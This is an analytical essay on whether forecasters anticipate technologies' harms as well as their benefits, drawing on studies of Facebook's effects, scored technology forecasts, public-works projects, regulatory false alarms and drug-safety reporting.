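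A study of Facebook's spread across colleges found that its arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about 22% of the effect of losing a job. By the study's estimate, this is equivalent to depression rising from 25 to 27 students in every hundred. The students most at risk of mental illness were affected most, and were also more likely to receive a diagnosis or take antidepressants. Facebook's spread was not random, because selective colleges got it first, but the result held in checks that allowed different groups of colleges to follow different trends.

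Braghieri and colleagues think that Facebook did harm by encouraging students to compare themselves unfavourably with others. The harm was greater for students who lived off campus, came from poorer families or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority, and so might have felt left out. After Facebook arrived, students also changed their beliefs about how much their peers drank. Kraut had warned of depression, but he expected it to come from people withdrawing from family and friends. Facebook had no news feed when these students became depressed, so a ranked feed cannot have been responsible.

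In the largest experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US election (*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, 2025). They offered $150 to a randomly chosen 27% for staying off the platform for six weeks, and $25 to the rest for staying off for one week. Everyone then reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the past four weeks.

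| | Improvement from staying off for six weeks | Group with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 0.060 standard deviations | People over 35 |
| Instagram | 0.041 standard deviations | Women under 25 |

An improvement of 0.060 would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of emotional state to about the 52nd, which is about a fifth of the average effect of psychological interventions. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for testing 61 outcomes, and they had not planned the comparisons between groups in advance. Meta, which owns both platforms, helped run the study, but the academics had the final say over the analysis and Meta could not block publication.

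Allcott and colleagues also applied the usual non-experimental methods to their own data and found that the answers were wrong in unpredictable directions. This is a serious problem for reviews of correlational studies, whichever side they support.

Allcott and colleagues measured the effect of one person leaving while their friends stay, so missing out may have offset part of the benefit. Their participants also spent most of the time they saved from Facebook, and all of the time they saved from Instagram, on other phone apps. Braghieri and colleagues measured the effect of a whole campus joining, at a time when students had few similar sites to use instead. If social media does harm mostly by changing how a group of friends behaves, studies that pay individuals to quit will underestimate that harm.

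The evidence on politics favours the sceptics, at least for 2020. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Mason, 2024), which reports on the same experiment, found that leaving either platform made people less politically active, mainly online, but had almost no effect on polarisation, turnout or belief that the election was legitimate. People who left Facebook may have known less general news but also believed less misinformation. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* lists several related papers, including "Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing". In another of these studies, researchers replaced the ranked feed with posts in date order, on the theory that this would reduce polarisation. Users spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not detectably change.

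The effects of quitting Facebook for six weeks during the 2020 election cannot show what a decade of earlier use did. In *Facebook went away. Political divides didn’t budge*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), Matthew Gentzkow says the platforms may have contributed to polarisation in the past. Most Americans had already taken sides by 2020, and six weeks off Facebook would not necessarily undo that.

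### Which harms did forecasters miss?

Everybody agrees that smog occurred, so the hard part of counting the harms that forecasters missed with cars was finding out whether anybody had predicted them. With social media, establishing that the harm occurred is at least as hard as finding out whether anybody predicted it.

| Harm | Early warning | Evidence that it occurred | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
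| Online crime | Mitchell, 1994 | Plain | Hit |
| Surveillance | 59% of experts, 2004 | Plain | Hit |
| Polarisation through filtering | Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson, 1996; Sunstein, 2001 | Little effect in 2020; earlier years unknown | Unsettled |
| Loneliness among new users | Kraut, 1998 | Faded within three years | Mostly a false alarm |
| Weaker concentration | Carr, 2008 | Mixed | Unsettled |
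| Depression from comparison with peers | None found; Kraut warned of depression from another cause | Small average effect on students | Probably a miss |

Only one harm in the table looks like a miss, and a generous judge would credit Kraut with foreseeing part of it. People who call social media an obvious failure of foresight usually assume that it caused most of the rise in depression among the young or in political polarisation. Braghieri and colleagues estimate that Facebook's arrival could explain about 24% of the increase in severe depression among college students over two decades, but say that this calculation rests on fairly strong assumptions.

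Counting the unsettled harms as false alarms would be just as wrong. Six weeks away from Instagram is a much shorter test than the 27 months of leaded petrol that Hayhurst found reassuring, and it may be too short to reverse any damage from years of use. Critics raised similar alarms about earlier media, which is a reason for caution about the current alarms but not evidence about social media.

The dispute is sharpest over children, and the best studies do not cover them. Allcott and colleagues recruited only adults, and Braghieri and colleagues studied college students. Governments have acted anyway. The US Senate held a hearing on social media and mental health in 2021, and a group of states sued Meta in 2023. Since December 2025, Australian law has required the main platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. The rule applies to whole groups of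 friends at once, so studying it could reveal effects that paying individuals to quit cannot. But it took effect across the whole country on the same day, so researchers cannot compare Australian children who got the rule earlier with those who got it later, as they could with colleges that got Facebook at different times. They will have to use slightly older teenagers or children in other countries for comparison.

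## Do larger collections of past forecasts show the same pattern?

Researchers have also scored collections of forecasts that cover many technologies. Some collections contain promises that a technology would arrive or do some good, and others contain warnings that it would do harm. In the best-known collection of promises, more than half failed. Nobody knows what share of warnings fail, although one widely cited study concluded that false alarms are rare.

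### How often promised inventions arrive

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which became a basic text for professional futurists. It listed 100 technical innovations that they considered "very likely" before the century ended. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, found that fewer than half had arrived by then.

Albright asked eight experts from industry and universities to rate each forecast independently on a scale of 1 to 5. A rating of 1 meant a truly remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 a good one that had come true, 3 one that might still come true, 4 one that was just wrong, and 5 "What were they thinking?" Albright averaged the ratings and counted a forecast as accurate if its average was 2 or lower. About 45 forecasts met this strict standard, under which a forecast rated 2 by seven experts and 3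 by the eighth would fail with an average of 2.125.

In Muehlhauser's (2016) *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, judges gave the highest ratings to forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, widespread use of computers in business, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and lasers for many purposes. They gave the lowest ratings to two forecasts of human hibernation, to nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, and to cheap ground-based defences against ballistic missiles.

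Albright also sorted the list into nine fields. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, and in no other field were more than about half right. By 1967 computers had been getting cheaper and more capable for years, so forecasters could extend that trend, but they had no similar trend for hibernation.

Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected a much better score. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on the list, but it is unclear what they meant. Muehlhauser infers their confidence from a second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets "give or take a factor of five", meaning probabilities between about 17% and 83%. If they thought those 25 were less likely than the main 100, they must have given each of the 100 a probability above 83%. On this reading, they were badly overconfident. But they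 also wrote that they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, and nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same list, so we can't tell whether anyone would have done better.

The 45% measures precision, the share of forecasts that came true. The hit rate is unknown because nobody counted the innovations that arrived by 2000 but weren't on the list. Albright's judges also assessed only whether an innovation had arrived, not whether it did any good, so business computers counted as a success regardless of their effect on office jobs.

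Other researchers have scored different collections by different rules. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, review several of them:

- Fye and colleagues scored technology forecasts that named a year. They counted a forecast as right if the event came within 30% of the forecast's time span. If someone predicted in 2000 that something would happen in 2010, any year from 2007 to 2013 would do.
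- In 1981, researchers wrote 18 scenarios for mental health care over the next 30 years, and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not.

ECRI, an American non-profit organisation that evaluates medical technology, compared its own predictions about four technologies, published between 2007 and 2010, with its updated views in late 2013 and 2014. The technologies were compact proton-beam machines for treating cancer, three-dimensional breast imaging, heart valves that surgeons insert through a blood vessel, and robot-assisted surgery. According to the trade magazine 24x7, 15 of the 20 early predictions were still sound.

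| Collection | Years ahead | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's list | 33 | Average rating of 2 or lower | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues, shorter forecasts | Up to 10 | Within 30% of the time span | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues, longer forecasts | 11 or more | Within 30% of the time span | 14% |
| Mental health scenarios | 30 | Happened, or did not, as predicted | 72% |
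| ECRI | 3 to 7 | Agreed with ECRI's later view | 75% |

The two highest scores are less impressive than they look. The mental health forecasters got 13 of 18 scenarios right, but someone tossing a coin for each would do at least that well about one time in 20. ECRI graded its own predictions against its own later opinion, and there were only 20 of them. All five errors concerned two of the four technologies. ECRI's co-authors recommended revising forecasts often, which is sensible, but a good score for the latest forecast is then little evidence that the one a hospital used when it bought the machine was accurate.

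Kott and Perconti ran their own test, which gave a more favourable result than Albright's. They collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about the technology of ground warfare in 2020, including some from a novel by an American army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists judged the forecasts and found their overall accuracy "quite high", with a large gap between technologies for handling information and technologies for physical effects. But the scoring was generous, because a system counted as available if anyone in any developed country had tested it, offered it for sale or used it experimentally, and the judges could give partial credit. Kott and Perconti worked for the US Army Research Laboratory, which has an interest in showing that such forecasts are useful.

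### Promises about society

Predicting what people will do with an invention is harder than predicting whether it will exist. For *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool studied forecasts made between 1876 and the Second World War about the telephone's social effects. Some were excellent. In 1878, when most telephones linked only two places, Alexander Graham Bell wrote to the organisers of a new telephone company in London and described wires running from homes, shops and factories to a central office that would connect them.

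Journalists and reformers, rather than the developers of the telephone system or experts in law enforcement, promised that the telephone would defeat crime. That promise failed. Callers could reach the police faster, but criminals could use telephones too.

The promise of less crime was a forecast of an indirect benefit, so it is a fair counterpart to Asimov's traffic jam, an indirect harm. Pool's study found few significant forecasts of the telephone's social effects, good or bad, by historians, social scientists or journalists. That finding fits better with indirect effects being hard to foresee than with harms being hard to foresee.

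The aviation forecasts of William Fielding Ogburn, then the leading American sociologist of technology, failed in a different way. He tried to work out side effects systematically in *The Social Effects of Aviation* (1946). According to the sociologist Daniel Bell, quoted in Caslon Analytics' online guide *forecasting*, Ogburn considered 21 areas of life, from religion and health to crime and farming, and began with population. He predicted that aviation would slightly reduce births. He reasoned that families had put off having children to afford a car, so some would have fewer children to afford an aircraft.

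The reasoning about cars may have been right, but few families ever bought an aircraft. A forecast of a side effect depends on a forecast of how many people will adopt the technology, and if the adoption forecast is wrong, careful reasoning about the consequences won't make the side-effect forecast accurate. Suppose a technology has a 45% chance of arriving, as on Kahn and Wiener's list, and would have a particular consequence half the time if it did. A forecast of that consequence would come true less than a quarter of the time, whether the consequence is a benefit or a harm.

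Inventors and scientists also promised indirect benefits. Richard Gatling wrote in 1877 that his rapid-firing gun would let one man do the work of a hundred and so mostly remove the need for large armies. The chemist Frederick Soddy wrote in 1908 that atomic power could "thaw the frozen poles" and make the world a garden. Caslon Analytics includes both in a list of failed predictions. Thawing the poles would now be seen as a disaster, so even a correct forecast of an effect can be wrong about whether people will want it.

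Lists like this can't be used to estimate how often forecasters fail, because the people who compile them look for failures. Some of the best-known examples are not genuine. Caslon Analytics notes that the American patent official who supposedly said in 1899 that everything had been invented never said it.

### Promises about public projects

Public works provide much more data on promised benefits. *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) covers 2,062 projects built in 104 countries between 1927 and 2013, including railways, roads, bridges, tunnels, dams, power stations, buildings and bus rapid transit (buses with their own lanes). Where records allowed, Flyvbjerg and Bester divided each project's actual benefit by the benefit planners had forecast when the government decided to build. They usually measured benefit by use in the first year, such as the number of passengers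 on a new railway.

Forecasts overstate benefits much more for some kinds of project than for others. New railways carried, on average, 34% fewer passengers than forecast. Bus rapid transit schemes fell 58% short, although the sample contained only six. But benefit forecasts for roads, bridges, buildings and power stations were fairly accurate on average, and the weighted average benefit across all projects was only 6% below forecast.

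Flyvbjerg and Bester think the true shortfalls are larger, since badly run projects are less likely to release their figures. But the way governments choose projects may make planners look more biased than they are. If a government compares ten proposals and builds the one that looks best on paper, it will often pick one with overestimated benefits, even if all ten estimates were honest.

Rail planners overestimated demand by a wide margin, even though they were forecasting the main use of a familiar technology only a few years ahead. This makes it hard to accept the popular claim that intended benefits are easy to foresee. The claim is more plausible if it means only that people can name the benefit in advance, since everybody knew that the railways were for carrying passengers.

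### Counting false alarms

The European Environment Agency's first *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* report (2001) only studied cases in which governments had ignored warnings. Its editors asked industry representatives for cases in which a government had taken precautions against a harm that turned out not to exist, but received no suitable ones. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner then searched for such cases in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). Hansen and Tickner describe the search in more detail in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the agency's 2013 report.

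Hansen and Tickner began with claims made by critics of regulation. They searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", interviewed experts, and listed 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. Nearly a third of the cases appear in the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*. They then checked each case against reviews by international bodies such as WHO, or against national reviews and journal articles where no international review existed.

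Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted to reduce the suspected risk and later evidence had given scientists "high confidence" (at least 67%) that the activity did not pose that risk. They sorted the other cases into five categories.

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out": uncertain or disputed evidence | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
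| Unregulated alarm: no government acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| "Too narrow a definition of risk": critics overlooked another hazard | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off: removing one risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Some of the sorting is persuasive. For example, critics called the fear of nitrites in bacon one of the great unfounded scares. Nitrites form chemicals in the body that cause cancer, but they also prevent botulism, a rare and often fatal form of food poisoning. In 1978 USDA told manufacturers to use less nitrite and to add a form of vitamin C, which blocks the harmful reaction. Within a year after monitoring began, nearly all bacon had no measurable amount of those chemicals. If the feared cancers never came, as critics say, that may be because the warning worked.

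Hansen and Tickner accepted four cases as false alarms:

- *Saccharin.* In 1977 the US required warnings on products containing this artificial sweetener because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists now generally agree that it does not do so in people.
- *Food irradiation.* The FDA withdrew permission for irradiated bacon in 1968, after a review found that animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving young. In 1981 WHO concluded that irradiated food was safe at the usual doses. Hansen and Tickner accept this only for consumers, because they could not rule out risks to workers.
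- *Swine flu.* After one soldier died of a new flu strain in New Jersey in 1976, President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate all Americans against an epidemic that never came.
- *Southern corn leaf blight.* In 1971 USDA had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a plant disease to destroy much of the harvest. The disease came back, but did far less damage than it had the year before.

Only saccharin and food irradiation were warnings about a technology. Swine flu and corn blight are natural diseases, so forecasts of those epidemics do not show how well people foresee the side effects of technology.

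The vaccination campaign itself, however, had a side effect. About 40 million people received the vaccine before the government stopped the programme because of reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December 1976 the government had received reports of 107 cases, six of them fatal. The disease struck roughly one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. The government also paid $83 million in compensation. Hansen and Tickner think the decision to vaccinate was defensible at the time, since every previous new flu strain had caused a major epidemic.

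The argument that governments can correct a false alarm quickly is less convincing. They did so with swine flu, but the FDA did not start allowing new uses of food irradiation until the early 1980s, about fifteen years after the alarm.

### Was the count biased?

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007) that Hansen and colleagues had counted uncertain risks as real for poor reasons. He said they had treated cautious official assumptions as measurements, ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes, and the assumed exposure of children to contaminated soil as evidence that dioxin was harming them. According to Cox, a researcher using such criteria could classify even non-existent risks as real, and so would find few false alarms.

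Cox is right that the two standards were unequal. A case could count as a real risk if there was a hazard and people were exposed to it, however small the harm. To count as a false alarm, a case needed high confidence that the activity was harmless, which is very hard for scientists to show. Hansen and Tickner mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had put only one substance in its category for things that probably do not cause cancer in people.

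Critics of the warnings about acid rain had said that it posed little or no threat to American forests, crops, lakes or health. A US government programme reported in 1996 that most forests were not then known to be suffering, but that acid rain had damaged some sensitive ones, especially spruce and fir at high altitude. Hansen and Tickner therefore classified acid rain as a real risk. That is fair to anyone who had warned that it would harm some forests, but generous to anyone who had said it would destroy forests everywhere, because that warning was *said* early enough but not correctly *sized*.

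Their decision not to count nuclear power as a false alarm is harder to defend. They based it partly on reactors being expensive and producing waste that is hard to store. These are real problems, but someone who predicted mass deaths from routine operation was wrong even if the electricity turned out to be expensive. The accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima were better grounds for the decision.

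Even so, Cox's objection does not show that false alarms are common. If Hansen and colleagues had called half of their 28 real risks uncertain, they would still have found only four false alarms. And many of the 28 are beyond reasonable dispute, including damage to the ozone layer, mercury in fish, and lung cancer from secondhand smoke. Critics had called all of these needless alarms, so their lists were unreliable too. Hansen and Tickner suspect that some companies encouraged such claims to cast doubt on real risks, as the makers of leaded petrol did.

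The larger problem is that Hansen and Tickner excluded alarms that never led to regulation, even if the feared harm did not occur, because they wanted to know how often governments regulate needlessly. For example, the alarm that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine might cause autism began in 1998 with a study of 12 children, and large studies later found no link. Health agencies continued to recommend the vaccine, so Hansen and Tickner counted it as unregulated. But the false alarm led many British parents to refuse the vaccine for their children.

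The share of false alarms among the 88 cases depends heavily on how one counts the unregulated and undecided ones:

| Counting rule | False alarms | Cases counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen and Tickner's | 4 | 88 | 5% |
| Leave out undecided and unregulated cases | 4 | 45 | 9% |
| Count unregulated alarms as false, leave out undecided cases | 15 | 56 | 27% |
| Count unregulated and undecided cases as false | 47 | 88 | 53% |

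The figures in the last two rows are too high because some unregulated alarms were justified. The Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device in that category, injured many women. Some undecided cases have become clearer since 2013. A review for WHO concluded in 2024 that mobile phones probably do not cause brain cancer. But the undecided cases also include BSE ("mad cow disease"), whose human form has killed nearly 180 people in Britain.

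None of these shares measures how often warnings in general are false, because the list includes only warnings that a critic had called false. Hansen and Tickner's four cases do not support their conclusion that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with ignored warnings. The compilers searched for false alarms, while the agency's editors selected the ignored warnings, so comparing the two sets cannot show which kind is more common.

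### Alarms that came and went

The sociologist Allan Mazur used a better sample, which included both true and false warnings because its cases had been chosen for being controversial. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* describes how he took 31 public controversies about technology between 1948 and 1971 from earlier work by Edward Lawless and judged, with about 30 years of hindsight, whether each warning had been true. Resources for the Future's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* lists DDT, asbestos, thalidomide, X-rays and the flavour enhancer MSG among the subjects.

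Mazur found that warnings from scientists at orthodox institutions were true more than twice as often as warnings that reached the press from government officials or citizen advocates. Scientists cannot be right more than 100% of the time, so the officials and advocates were right less than half the time. The estimate is rough because it rests on 31 cases, but it suggests that false alarms were fairly common among warnings that reached the newspapers. The cases were also controversial enough to attract attention, so the result may not apply to warnings that stayed in specialist journals, like the early ones about DDT.

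New media have repeatedly caused similar alarms. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. Parents later worried about television, then video games, then smartphones. The psychologist Amy Orben described the cycle in 2020. A new medium becomes popular with children, and adults worry. Politicians want to respond and ask scientists for evidence. The scientists start almost from scratch, because research on the previous medium gives them little theory to build on. Before they reach an answer, children and the public's worry have moved on to a newer medium. Orben warned that psychology could become "an accomplice to a never-ending Sisyphean cycle of technology panics", a passage that *Psychology needs to get tired of winning* quotes.

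According to Orben, researchers often turned to something else before settling whether radio or television harmed children, so many of the earlier media alarms belong with the cases that Hansen and Tickner left undecided, not with the false alarms. An alarm can also fade because people get used to the technology. *What I didn’t grow up with is dangerous* (2023) reports that personal experience of a new technology makes people less likely to believe that it corrupts the young. Socrates complained that writing would weaken memory, and in 1565 the scholar Conrad Gessner complained that printing bombarded people with information. Hardly anyone now objects to books, but readers probably do memorise less than people who had no books, so Socrates may have been right about the effect on memory.

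Privacy is similar. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* (2026) describes "privacy panic cycles," from early portable cameras to drones, in which people accepted each device as they became familiar with it. Acceptance may mean that the harm never came, or that it came and people put up with it, as Americans did with road deaths.

### The comparison that nobody has made

No existing dataset allows a proper test of the popular claim. Researchers would need to choose a set of technologies before anyone knew how they would turn out, collect what a fixed group of forecasters had said about each one, list the benefits and harms that followed, and score both by the same rule.

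The existing studies use such different rules for judging forecasts that their results cannot be compared. Kott and Perconti could count a forecast as true if there was one tested system anywhere in the world. By that rule, a single confirmed poisoning could make a warning true. Hansen and Tickner called a warning false only if a government had acted on it and scientists were confident that the risk did not exist. By that rule, a promise would fail only if a government had backed it and scientists were confident that it would never come true, so the promise of human hibernation would probably still be undecided.

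The data are also lopsided because technology forecasters mostly forecast machines. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) defines the activity as predicting the invention, timing, performance or spread of something "serving some useful purpose", which would exclude a forecast of smog. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published a long-range forecast in 1964. It had asked experts to name scientific breakthroughs that were urgently needed and feasible within 50 years, so their answers were bound to be benefits.

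Flyvbjerg and Bester come closest to scoring both sides by one rule, because they divided the actual figure by the forecast for costs as well as benefits. On average, planners underestimated the cost of all eight types of project and did not underestimate the benefits of any. Cost overruns averaged between 24% for roads and 85% for dams, so planners were usually further out on costs than on benefits. The two errors compound each other. Suppose a railway is supposed to bring $2 of benefit for every $1 it costs. If it has the average 40% cost overrun and 34% passenger shortfall, it will bring:

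2 × (0.66 ÷ 1.40) ≈ $0.94

The railway would therefore lose money for society. This is decent evidence that planners err in favour of their own projects when estimating both costs and benefits. But only 327 of the projects had figures for both, and the costs covered only construction, not noise, pollution or accidents. Planners always know that a railway will cost money to build, so these data show how well they estimate a cost they already expect, not whether they notice harms that nobody has asked them to estimate.

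## Why would side effects be harder to forecast than benefits?

Nobody has fairly compared forecasts of benefit with forecasts of harm, but there are plausible reasons why harms would be harder to foresee. According to Do and colleagues' summary, Merton argued in 1936 that people fail to anticipate consequences because they lack knowledge or reason badly, because their values seem to demand an action regardless of its results, or because a prediction changes what people do. He also described an "imperious immediacy of interest", in which people want one result so much that they do not consider others.

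Later writers have proposed more specific causes. Some can prevent anyone from noticing a harm. There may be too many possible harms to check, a harm may appear only after many people have used the technology for years, or insects, bacteria or users may adapt to the technology. Others lead people to ignore a harm that somebody already knows about. Forecasters may profit from adoption, people tend to think that things they like are safe, and those who understand the harm may belong to a different profession. Research can uncover a hidden harm but does little about one that people know of and ignore.

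### Too many possible harms to check

Designers know what benefit they want, so they can describe it in advance and test for it, but they have no similar description of the harms. The makers of the first household refrigerators knew their product should keep food cold. To foresee its harms, they would have had to think of poisonous gas leaking from the pipes, children shutting themselves inside and, once manufacturers switched to less poisonous gases, damage to the ozone layer.

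Suppose a new product could cause 40 different harms, and each has a 5% chance of occurring, independently of the others.

chance of at least one harm = 1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%

average number of harms = 40 × 0.05 = 2

Some harm is very likely, although each particular harm is unlikely. If each possible harm has an independent 5% chance of happening, a forecaster who warns of ten picked at random will be wrong about all ten 60% of the time and about at least nine 91% of the time.

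| Forecaster | Harms named | Hits, on average | Hit rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks ten at random | 10 | 0.5 | 25% | 5% |
| Names every possible harm | 40 | 2 | 100% | 5% |
| Knows which ten are likeliest | 10 | 1.4 | 70% | 14% |

The last row assumes that ten of the harms have a 14% chance each and the other 30 have a 2% chance each, which still makes two harms on average. Expertise helps a great deal, but even this specialist is wrong about more than eight warnings in ten, and a public that judged her by her record might well stop listening. Someone who predicts only that the product will do what its makers intend has to get just one forecast right, and even on Kahn and Wiener's list, about 45% of such forecasts succeeded.

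The calculation overstates the chance of at least one harm because real harms are not independent, since most of them occur only if people adopt the product. If wide adoption has a 50% chance, and each harm has a 10% chance if that happens, the average is still two harms, but the chance of at least one falls to about 49%. Nobody knows how many harms are possible for a real technology, either.

### How researchers measure benefit and harm in drug trials

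Researchers can test this explanation in medicine, where they measure benefits and harms in the same patients. If harms are hard to find because the list of possible harms is open-ended, we would expect trial designers to define benefits in advance and collect data on harms less systematically.

Designers of drug trials choose a few measures of benefit beforehand, but they collect "numerous, undefined" adverse events, meaning anything bad that happens to a patient during treatment, whatever the cause (Phillips, Hazell and colleagues, 2019). *Analysis and reporting of adverse events in randomised controlled trials*, the source of that description, reviewed 184 drug trials, with almost 500,000 participants, that four leading medical journals published in 2015 and 2016. Only 29% of the reports gave details of the questions or diaries that researchers used to prompt patients about harm, and 31%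 described a planned analysis of harms. Forty trials had a rule for stopping early if the drug clearly worked, but only five had one for stopping because it was doing harm.

Whether an event is used to measure benefit or harm can depend on the trial. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, gives the example of heart attacks. In a trial of aspirin for people at risk of heart disease, preventing heart attacks is the benefit, so researchers normally define a heart attack precisely and recruit enough patients to detect a difference. In a trial of painkillers for arthritis, a heart attack is a possible harm, and researchers may learn of it only if somebody mentions it.

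The CONSORT guide also cites an overview of 13 reviews, in which only 40% of trials defined the harms they measured and 44% explained how they collected the data. Hodkinson, Kirkham and colleagues (2013), in *Reporting of harms data in RCTs*, had already found inadequate reporting across seven earlier assessments. None of the 184 reports that Phillips and colleagues read referred to the guidance on reporting harms, which had existed since 2004. Phillips and Cornelius (2025), in *Trials special series*, still call the analysis of harms "historically neglected".

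This evidence supports the search explanation, but poor reports do not prove that researchers failed to look, and about four-fifths of the 184 reports did include results of clinical examinations or laboratory tests. Trial designers are also less careful about benefits than the contrast suggests. According to the CONSORT guide, only half of the trials published in 2000 and 2006 specified their main outcome, and a comparison of 102 trials with their original plans found that 62% had changed, added or dropped at least one main outcome.

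A study of cancer drugs tests more directly whether searching for harm reveals more of it. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) followed 52 drugs that the FDA approved early, on preliminary evidence, between 2011 and 2020. By April 2025 the agency had taken safety action on 36 of them, usually by adding a warning to the label. It had acted on 12 of the 13 drugs whose required follow-up studies included a safety analysis, and on 24 of the other 39. More searching probably did reveal more harm, but the agency may also have required safety analyses for drugs it already suspected were harmful, and 13 drugs is a small sample.

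### Harms that need many people or many years

Most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to the medical news site MDedge. The median trial in Phillips and colleagues' review had 556 patients. Suppose half of those patients take a drug that causes liver failure in one person in 1,000.

chance of seeing at least one case = 1 − 0.999²⁷⁸ ≈ 24%

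If a drug causes liver failure in 1 of every 1,000 people who take it, a trial might see no cases, and a single case could easily pass for bad luck. Yet if a million people later take the drug, about 1,000 of them will have liver failure. Trials rarely miss benefits this way, because designers normally make a trial large enough to detect the benefit. A reassuring result about harms may mean very little. Phillips and colleagues describe a trial of 171 patients that reported no significant increase in adverse events, although it had only a 13% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one observed.

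Many drug harms come to light after approval. Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed 222 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 71 of them (32%) had a new safety problem serious enough for the agency to act, and the first action came a median of 4.2 years after approval. *Inconsistencies among European Union Pharmaceutical Regulator Safety Communications* reports a similar share in Europe, 53 of 185 new medicines (29%) approved over the same years.

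Regulators kept nearly all of these drugs on the market. Downing and colleagues counted three withdrawals, against 61 new or stronger boxed warnings (the most serious kind on an American label) and 59 safety announcements. In Canada, companies or regulators withdrew 22 of the 528 drugs approved between 1990 and 2009, 19 of them for safety reasons, according to *How safe are new drugs?*. So forecasters missed part of the harm for about three in ten of these drugs, but seldom enough of it to lead to a withdrawal. Some of the new warnings must concern risks that doctors already knew about but had underestimated, so 32% is not the share of drugs with a harm that nobody foresaw.

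The harms that lead to a drug's withdrawal can take years to notice. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* gives a median of eight years between a drug's launch and the first report of the reaction, and 18 years between launch and the first withdrawal. For drugs launched after 1960, the medians were four and ten years. Doctors have probably become quicker to notice harm, but part of the drop arises because the study includes only withdrawn drugs, so it misses recent ones whose harms have not yet led to withdrawal.

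Some harms, such as smog, depend on how many people use a technology at once, so even a long trial cannot reveal them. This is one reason for the Collingridge dilemma.

### Adaptation

A technology can also change the conditions in which it was tested, as DDT and penicillin did by selecting for resistance. Bocconi University's *Is Technology our Enemy?* calls this the "red queen effect", after the Lewis Carroll character who must keep running to stay in the same place. The essay also gives the examples of cancer cells that become resistant to drugs and criminals who redesign malicious software to get past new defences.

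People also adapt to new technology, often in ways that reduce a benefit or turn it into a harm. Bliss, Butler and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Unforeseen Harms of Technology*, use self-driving cars to explain the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently leads people to use more of it. Suppose a self-driving car emits 20% less carbon dioxide per mile. If passengers who can now work or sleep on the way travel more than 25% further, total emissions rise, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. An engineer who measured only emissions per mile would correctly report a reduction but miss the rise in total emissions.

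In *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, Andrews (2024) cites a hospital that introduced a computer system for doctors' orders to reduce medical errors, after which significantly more patients died. The system did not work as its designers had expected. Andrews argues that a new technology replaces only one part of what people do, and that trouble can arise while they learn the new procedures and rules it requires.

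Harm can be foreseen even when it comes from adaptation. Melander foresaw resistance to insecticides but not how soon it would come, which is the hard part. Adaptation can also reduce harm, since drivers, doctors and regulators learn to use a technology more safely.

### Who gains from looking for harm?

A company that sells a technology gains when people adopt it, while much of the harm may fall on others. Suppose an industrial process saves a factory owner $1 million a year and costs each of a million neighbours $3. Society loses $2 million overall, but no neighbour has a good reason to hire a chemist to detect the harm. According to Bocconi University's essay, the owner also has no reason to pay for a remedy unless regulators or courts require it.

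Medicine has the best evidence that people leave out harms they know about. Golder, Loke and colleagues (2016), in *Reporting of Adverse Events in Published and Unpublished Studies*, collected comparisons of journal articles with unpublished documents about the same trials, such as companies' reports to regulators. A median of 46% of the published documents had information on adverse events, compared with 95% of the unpublished ones. Someone who read only the published versions would have missed a median of 64% of the events. These omissions also leave systematic reviews incomplete. *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* describes an analysis in which 79% of 322 reviews lacked full data on the main harm.

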